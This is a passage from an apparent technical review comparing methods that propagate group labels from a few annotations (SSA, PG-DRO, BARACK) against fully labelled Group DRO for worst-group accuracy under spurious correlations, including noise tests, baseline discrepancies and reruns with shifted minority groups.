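With 10% of the annotations wrong, the prototypes move closer together, but the direction from one to the other stays the same. In the earlier two-dimensional bird example, the water and land prototypes would move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0). Cosine similarity ignores length, so no image would change its label. Each real prototype is the average of only 20 images, so a few wrong annotations also shift the direction somewhat, and this matters more when four of the 20 are wrong than when two are.

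Errors in the propagated labels carry over into training. Given the predicted group sizes, flipping 10% of the labels moves about 31 malignant images into the ruler pseudo-group and 16 out of it. The pseudo-group then has 174 images, 18% of which are there only because of the flips.

When 20% of the expert annotations are wrong, SpurCon scores 58.9% and the reweighted regression scores 58.6%. Nadir and colleagues say SpurCon still beats the regression here, but SpurCon's standard deviation in that test is 4.6 points, so the two are effectively tied. When 20% of the propagated labels are wrong, SpurCon scores below the regression, but this second comparison puts SpurCon at a disadvantage because the regression's labels had no added errors.

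*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports a similar test for a method that infers groups without attribute annotations. The researchers selected a percentage of the training examples at random and assigned each one a random subgroup from its own class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high when they selected less than 10% of the examples. If the attribute has two values and the random draw can repeat the existing label, only about half of the selected labels change, so selecting 10% of the examples makes about 5% of the labels wrong.

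Random corruption cannot show what patterned errors would do. It flips the labels of clear and barely visible rulers equally often, so the images left in each pseudo-group are still typical of it. An annotator who always overlooks rulers at the edge of a photograph would shift the prototypes in a consistent direction, and averaging more annotations would not correct the shift. The 65.0% result with no added errors already includes the predictor's real mistakes, so the test measures how much additional random errors worsen the result.

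A harder test would concentrate the errors where they could do the most harm. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* partly does this by corrupting up to 60% of the labels in minority groups and none elsewhere. It corrupts class labels, but one could corrupt group labels in the same way, starting with the examples that are hardest for a trained classifier.

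### When clustering supplies the labels

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared true group labels with inferred ones under much harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation combined, including ten from each minority group, only two of which were for validation. They started with networks that already relied on a spurious attribute and tried to correct them with four methods that need group labels, including DFR and Group DRO.

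Delzer and Bender infer group labels by clustering explanations, not from partial annotation. They use SpRAy, which maps the features in each image that most influenced the network's decision, then looks for clusters of similar maps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they usually drew the cluster boundaries by hand. The table shows the precision of the inferred minority groups and the worst-group accuracy of two of the methods.

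| Dataset | Spurious attribute | Precision for minority groups | DFR, true / inferred | Group DRO, true / inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | background brightness | 100%, 82% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 50.3% / 49.0% |
| Squares, one minority group | background brightness | 100% | 50.0% / 45.2% | 58.8% / 56.0% |
| CelebA, smiling | strength of a watermark | 20%, 58% | 34.1% / 18.8% | 4.8% / 40.8% |
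| Camelyon17, cancer in tissue | colour cast of the hospital's images | 82% | 60.5% / 57.5% | 75.6% / 38.6% |
| Follicles, stage of growth | follicle size | 76%, 63% | 70.8% / 66.7% | 66.7% / 59.3% |

Across all four methods, inferred labels gave a lower worst-group accuracy in 14 of 20 comparisons, but the individual differences are unreliable. On the smiling task, Group DRO did 36 points better with inferred labels, even though 80% of the images in one minority pseudo-group were wrongly assigned. On Squares with one minority group, P-ClArC's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 32.2%, even though the inferred labels were almost perfect. With two validation images per minority group, choosing the best version of a model is partly luck.

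Wrong labels also made model selection worse. On the smiling task, another method, RR-ClArC, used inferred labels to produce a model that did about as well on the test data as the best one produced with true labels. But Delzer and Bender selected a much weaker model because mislabelled validation images gave it a better score. BARACK and SSA avoid this problem by tuning on true annotations, so wrong labels affect their final classifiers only during training.

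SpRAy sometimes found the wrong attribute. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar at the edge, and it grouped blond and non-blond celebrities by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. This kind of failure is much less likely when a predictor learns the attribute from annotated examples, so these results probably overstate the risk for methods like BARACK.

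Clustering can cause systematic errors even when some annotations are available. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) introduces COBRA, which condenses a training set into a few synthetic images while trying to keep them fair to every group. To fill in missing group labels, it clusters the images and gives each cluster the most common group label among its annotated members. If a cluster contains 90 women and 10 men who look like them, all 10 men will probably be labelled as women.

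Accuracy fell and bias rose as fewer group labels were known, especially below 25%. Compared with full annotation, results worsened more on two more complex image datasets, CIFAR10-S and BFFHQ, though COBRA remained less biased than ordinary distillation throughout. These results don't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Separating them would take a label-flipping test like BARACK's, with randomly chosen mistakes and the same confusion matrix as the predicted labels.

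## How close propagated labels come to full annotation

Teams that propagate group labels care mostly about the final classifier, so researchers compare a classifier trained on predicted groups with one trained on true groups using Group DRO. Nam and colleagues did this for SSA on four datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, its standard deviation over three runs and, in brackets, the number of examples with group labels. Group DRO's counts include the validation set, which it needs for tuning.

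| Dataset | SSA, 5% of validation set | SSA, whole validation set | Group DRO, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.1% ± 0.7 (60) | 89.0% ± 0.6 (1,199) | 89.2% ± 0.2 (5,994) |
| CelebA | 86.7% ± 1.1 (993) | 89.8% ± 1.3 (19,867) | 88.5% ± 1.2 (182,637) |
| MultiNLI | 76.5% ± 1.9 (4,123) | 76.6% ± 0.7 (82,462) | 76.6% ± 0.4 (288,637) |
| CivilComments | 69.5% ± 1.2 (2,259) | 69.9% ± 2.0 (45,180) | 69.1% ± 1.5 (314,218) |

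With the whole validation set, SSA came within 0.2 points of Group DRO on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and scored slightly higher on the other two datasets. With 5% of the validation set, SSA used at most 1.4% as many labels as Group DRO, yet scored only about 2 points lower on the image datasets and about the same on the text datasets. Even on Waterbirds, where the shortfall was largest, SSA closed 87% of the gap between ERM's 72.6% and Group DRO's score.

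The pseudo-labels also worked with a second training method, Correct-N-Contrast (CNC), which makes the features of two images more similar if they share a class but differ in the spurious attribute. CNC reached 89.2% with SSA's pseudo-labels and 90.0% with true labels on Waterbirds, and 87.6% and 87.4% on CelebA.

Ghosal and Li report even better results for PG-DRO. With the whole validation set annotated, it scored higher than their own fully labelled Group DRO on all four datasets:

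| Dataset | PG-DRO | Group DRO, all labels | PG-DRO's lead | SSA's lead over Nam and colleagues' Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.0% ± 0.6 | 90.7% ± 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| CelebA | 90.0% ± 0.9 | 88.7% ± 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| MultiNLI | 78.9% ± 0.9 | 77.5% ± 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| CivilComments | 73.6% ± 1.8 | 69.1% ± 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

### A lead of two or three faces

The experiments make a large loss from propagation unlikely, but they do not show that propagation beats full annotation. On CelebA, PG-DRO scored 89.4% with 988 annotated faces, and Group DRO scored 88.7% with 182,637. Ghosal and Li conclude that PG-DRO outperforms Group DRO, but a 0.7-point lead is weak evidence when Group DRO's result has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. SSA's larger lead of 1.3 points is also uncertain, because with three runs per method its 95% confidence interval goes from about −1.5 to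 +4 points.

With only a tenth of the validation set, PG-DRO's CelebA accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.6% and SSA's from 89.8% to 90.0%. Fewer labels should not improve accuracy, so differences of this size are probably also due to chance.

PG-DRO's 4.5-point lead on CivilComments is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't necessarily mean that predicted labels are better than true ones. Nam and colleagues, whose setup Ghosal and Li largely follow, train on four coarse groups but score on 16, so even perfect training labels would not describe the groups being scored.

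Repeated runs also use the same test images, so their standard deviations don't reflect errors in the test set. Waterbirds is known to mislabel three species of landbird, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, corrected these labels and measured a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% for Group DRO, compared with the 90.6% they list for the original dataset. The correction therefore raises accuracy by about 3.5 points, more than any difference between SSA, PG-DRO and Group DRO on Waterbirds.

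CelebA's test set has only 180 images of blond men. If they are the worst group, SSA's 1.3-point lead amounts to two or three images. Another sample of 180 could easily move either method's accuracy by 2 points, although some of that variation cancels out of the comparison when both methods are tested on the same images.

### Different baselines in different papers

Results with full annotation vary between papers. On Waterbirds, fully labelled Group DRO reached 89.2% in Nam and colleagues' experiments, 90.7% in Ghosal and Li's, 90.9% in Sohoni and colleagues', and 91.4% in the original work by Sagawa and colleagues. SSA's 89.0% is 0.2 points below the lowest of these and 2.4 points below the highest.

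The correction term for small groups may be one cause, since it also made a large difference to PG-DRO on Waterbirds. Sohoni and colleagues followed Sagawa and colleagues in setting its constant to 2 on that dataset, while Nam and colleagues don't list the term among their settings.

These differences also affect comparisons between propagation methods. For their main results, Ghosal and Li copied SSA's scores from Nam and colleagues instead of rerunning it. PG-DRO appears to beat SSA by 2.0 points on Waterbirds, but Ghosal and Li's Group DRO also beat Nam and colleagues' Group DRO by 1.5 points. Most of PG-DRO's lead could therefore come from differences in code or tuning. If we compare each method with the Group DRO result from its own paper, PG-DRO's advantage over SSA shrinks to 0.5 points on Waterbirds and disappears on CelebA. It remains 1.4 points on MultiNLI and 3.7 on CivilComments.

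The 5% budget also doesn't count all the annotation work. SSA reuses its annotated set to choose the best version of the final classifier. This doesn't contaminate the test results, but it makes the choice noisy because 5% of CelebA's validation set contains only eight blond men, so each one changes the measured accuracy for that group by 12.5 points.

Nam and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by reusing the final classifier's learning rate and weight penalty from Liu and colleagues, who had tuned them with annotated validation sets. A team with a new dataset and 60 annotated images would have no such settings to reuse.

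### BARACK and the annotated images alone

Sohoni and colleagues ran BARACK ten times, each with a different random selection of annotated images, so their standard deviations include the variation due to which images were annotated. To test whether propagation was necessary, they also trained Group DRO on only the annotated images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Annotated training images per group | Waterbirds, annotated images only | Waterbirds, BARACK-Base | CelebA, annotated images only | CelebA, BARACK-Base |
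|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% ± 3.6 | 83.0% ± 5.9 | 56.9% ± 13.1 | 81.1% ± 3.2 |
| 16 | 83.9% ± 1.4 | 86.9% ± 2.3 | 75.5% ± 5.9 | 83.0% ± 4.1 |
| 32 | 86.9% ± 1.0 | 89.6% ± 0.9 | 76.6% ± 4.4 | 83.8% ± 2.7 |
| 64 | not possible | not possible | 79.0% ± 4.4 | 84.3% ± 2.0 |

Propagation helped at every budget. On CelebA with 32 images per group, it added 7.2 points. On U-CIFAR10 with the same budget, the annotated images alone gave 88.6%, about the same as ERM on the full training set, while BARACK-Base reached 94.5%.

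The gain on Waterbirds was only 2.7 points at 32 images per group. One reason may be that the annotated images already include 32 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so propagation can add at most 24 more. Annotating 64 images per group was not possible because this group has only 56.

On CelebA, BARACK-Base remained 5.5 points below the 89.3% that Group DRO reached with every label. Going from 32 to 64 annotated images per group added only half a point. SSA did better, reaching 86.7% with 5% of the validation set annotated and far fewer annotated blond men. Tuning might explain the difference, because Sohoni and colleagues chose learning rates and weight penalties separately for each run, using only that run's small annotated validation set. A better version of Group DRO doesn't explain it, since the two papers' fully labelled baselines are within a point of each other.

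With very few annotations, BARACK-Base could also do worse than methods that use group labels only for tuning. With eight annotated images per group on Waterbirds, it scored 83.0%, below JTT's 88.0% and EIIL's 87.3%. However, JTT and EIIL had the advantage of tuning on all 1,199 annotated validation images, while BARACK-Base used 32 annotated images for training and 32 for validation.

### What 32 images per group cost

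BARACK's budget on CelebA is only 256 images, with 32 per group for training and 32 per group for validation. But to find 32 blond men, annotators would have to look through about 3,750 random faces, or about 560 if they look only at blond ones, and roughly as many again for the validation set.

On Waterbirds, the same search would cover just over a quarter of the training set. On U-CIFAR10, annotators would have to look at about 1,900 vehicles to find 32 airplanes.

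Annotators could search with less effort by starting with the images that an ERM model misclassifies, since many of these belong to minority groups. But they would mostly find examples that are hard for the classifier, and a predictor trained on these might do worse on the rest of each group.

### What the Waterbirds validation set gives SSA

On Waterbirds, SSA draws its annotated images from the balanced validation set. With 10% of that set, SSA trained its predictor on 58 images, six of which showed waterbirds on land. A random sample of 58 training images would contain fewer than one on average, and about half of these samples would contain none. A team would have to annotate around 510 random training images to expect six, or about 120 if it annotated only waterbirds.

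CelebA is a fairer test than Waterbirds because its validation and training sets have nearly the same group proportions. Blond men make up 0.92% of the validation set and 0.85% of the training set. SSA's 86.7% on CelebA with 993 annotations is therefore better evidence than its 87.1% on Waterbirds with 60.

### Groups and attributes that nobody annotated

A small random sample can miss a group. More than 40% of random samples of 100 CelebA faces would contain no blond men. With such a sample, BARACK-Base would label every blond man in the training set as a blond woman, because its frequency adjustment gives a group with no annotated examples a probability of zero. Group DRO would then treat all blond people as one group.

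SSA and PG-DRO predict gender separately from hair colour, so they can learn what men look like from men who are not blond. But if every blond person in the annotated set were a woman, the predictor could learn to use blond hair as a sign of being female. Tuning would not reveal the mistake, because there would be no annotated blond men to test the predictor on.

An attribute missing from the annotations is harder to notice than a missing group. In the standard CelebA test set, 16 of the 180 blond men wear glasses. A classifier could get all 16 wrong and still be 91% accurate on blond men, which is better than the worst-group accuracy of SSA or PG-DRO. Neither perfect gender labels nor a larger set annotated only for gender would reveal the problem.

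Jo and colleagues tested this case by rearranging CelebA so that the blond men in the training set had no glasses and those in the test set all wore them. Group DRO with true gender labels had a worst-group accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. The rearrangement probably also created a new shortcut, because every man with glasses in the training set was now non-blond.

### Reruns with shifted minority groups

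Jo and colleagues did not test SSA on the rearranged data. The SSA scores they list for the original Waterbirds and CelebA match Nam and colleagues' figures, so they are not independent confirmation. On CMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which a quarter of the class labels are deliberately wrong, they list a worst-group accuracy of 71.1% for SSA, 2 points below fully labelled Group DRO. The standard deviations are below half a point, so this shortfall is clearer than any in Nam and colleagues' main results with the whole validation set.

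Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, reran both SSA and PG-DRO on three datasets with a shift inside the minority group. They left out Waterbirds because of its wrong labels, its small size and the lack of remaining differences between methods. The shifts were:

- **CMNIST:** the minority digits are upright in the training set and rotated by 90 degrees in the validation and test sets.
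- **CelebA:** blond men have no glasses in the training and validation sets and wear glasses in the test set.
- **CivilComments:** the minority group is toxic comments that mention Black people. In the training set, none of these also mention White people, while in the test set all of them do.

For SSA and PG-DRO, Shen and colleagues annotated a random 5% of the validation set for CMNIST, 15% for CelebA and 3% for CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

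| Method | Group labels | CMNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none for training | 1.6% ± 1.7 | 25.0% ± 2.6 | 36.8% ± 4.6 |
| SSA | small sample | 70.0% ± 2.9 | 58.6% ± 2.3 | 27.4% ± 8.6 |
| PG-DRO | small sample | 64.3% ± 2.0 | 66.7% ± 1.0 | 16.1% ± 3.1 |
| Group DRO | all | 71.3% ± 1.3 | 59.2% ± 0.1 | 34.8% ± 6.0 |
| Bi-PG-DRO | small sample | 71.7% ± 0.8 | 76.7% ± 3.4 | 68.2% ± 0.2 |
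| Bi-GDRO | all | 73.9% ± 0.9 | 77.0% ± 4.3 | 57.9% ± 5.1 |

SSA's central result holds up fairly well. On CMNIST and CelebA, it is within 1.3 points of Group DRO trained with all the group labels. On CivilComments it is 7 points lower, but results vary so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. SSA also shares Group DRO's weaknesses. Both misclassify about 40% of blond men with glasses, and both do worse than ERM on CivilComments.

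PG-DRO does not consistently outperform SSA. It was 8 points better on CelebA but almost 6 points worse on CMNIST and 11 points worse on CivilComments. Shen and colleagues used mostly default settings for SSA and tuned only the small-group correction for both methods. Better tuning might change which method does better, but soft labels don't guarantee an improvement.

The last two methods in the table are Shen and colleagues' own. Bi-PG-DRO keeps PG-DRO's soft group labels but learns the group predictor and the classifier together. An inner problem fits the last layer $W$ to the unannotated examples with PG-DRO's objective. An outer problem adjusts the earlier layers $\theta$, the group predictor $\phi$ and the strength of the group reweighting $\eta$. Leaving out the penalties on large weights, the outer objective is

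$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\eta}\; \max_g L_g^{\text{val}}(W;\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\phi)$$

Here, $L_g^{\text{val}}$ is the loss of group $g$ on annotated validation examples, $\pi$ contains the group shares in the annotated data, and $\pi_\phi$ contains the shares that the predictor assigns to the unannotated data. The second term keeps $\pi_\phi$ close to $\pi$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Bi-GDRO is the version for fully annotated training data and uses true groups instead of predicted ones.

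This objective does not directly reward correct group predictions. When Shen and colleagues removed the second term, the predictor became inaccurate, but the classifier's worst-group accuracy on the validation set fell much less. The predicted groups are then closer to learned training weights, like those in GSR, than to estimates of people's gender.

Bi-PG-DRO came within 0.3 points of Bi-GDRO on CelebA and 2.2 points on CMNIST, so a small annotated sample can still replace most of the group labels when the training method is better suited to the shift. On CivilComments, it scored 10 points higher than Bi-GDRO, but that result may be unreliable because 3% of the validation set contains only about 16 toxic comments that mention Black people.

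These reruns cover only two classes and four groups per dataset. With more groups, a random sample is more likely to miss one, and BARACK's equal sampling requires more searches for rare examples. The best evidence for many groups is GroupCoOp's close match to true labels on Living17's 68 groups, but GroupCoOp trained its predictor on a whole annotated validation set rather than a few dozen images.
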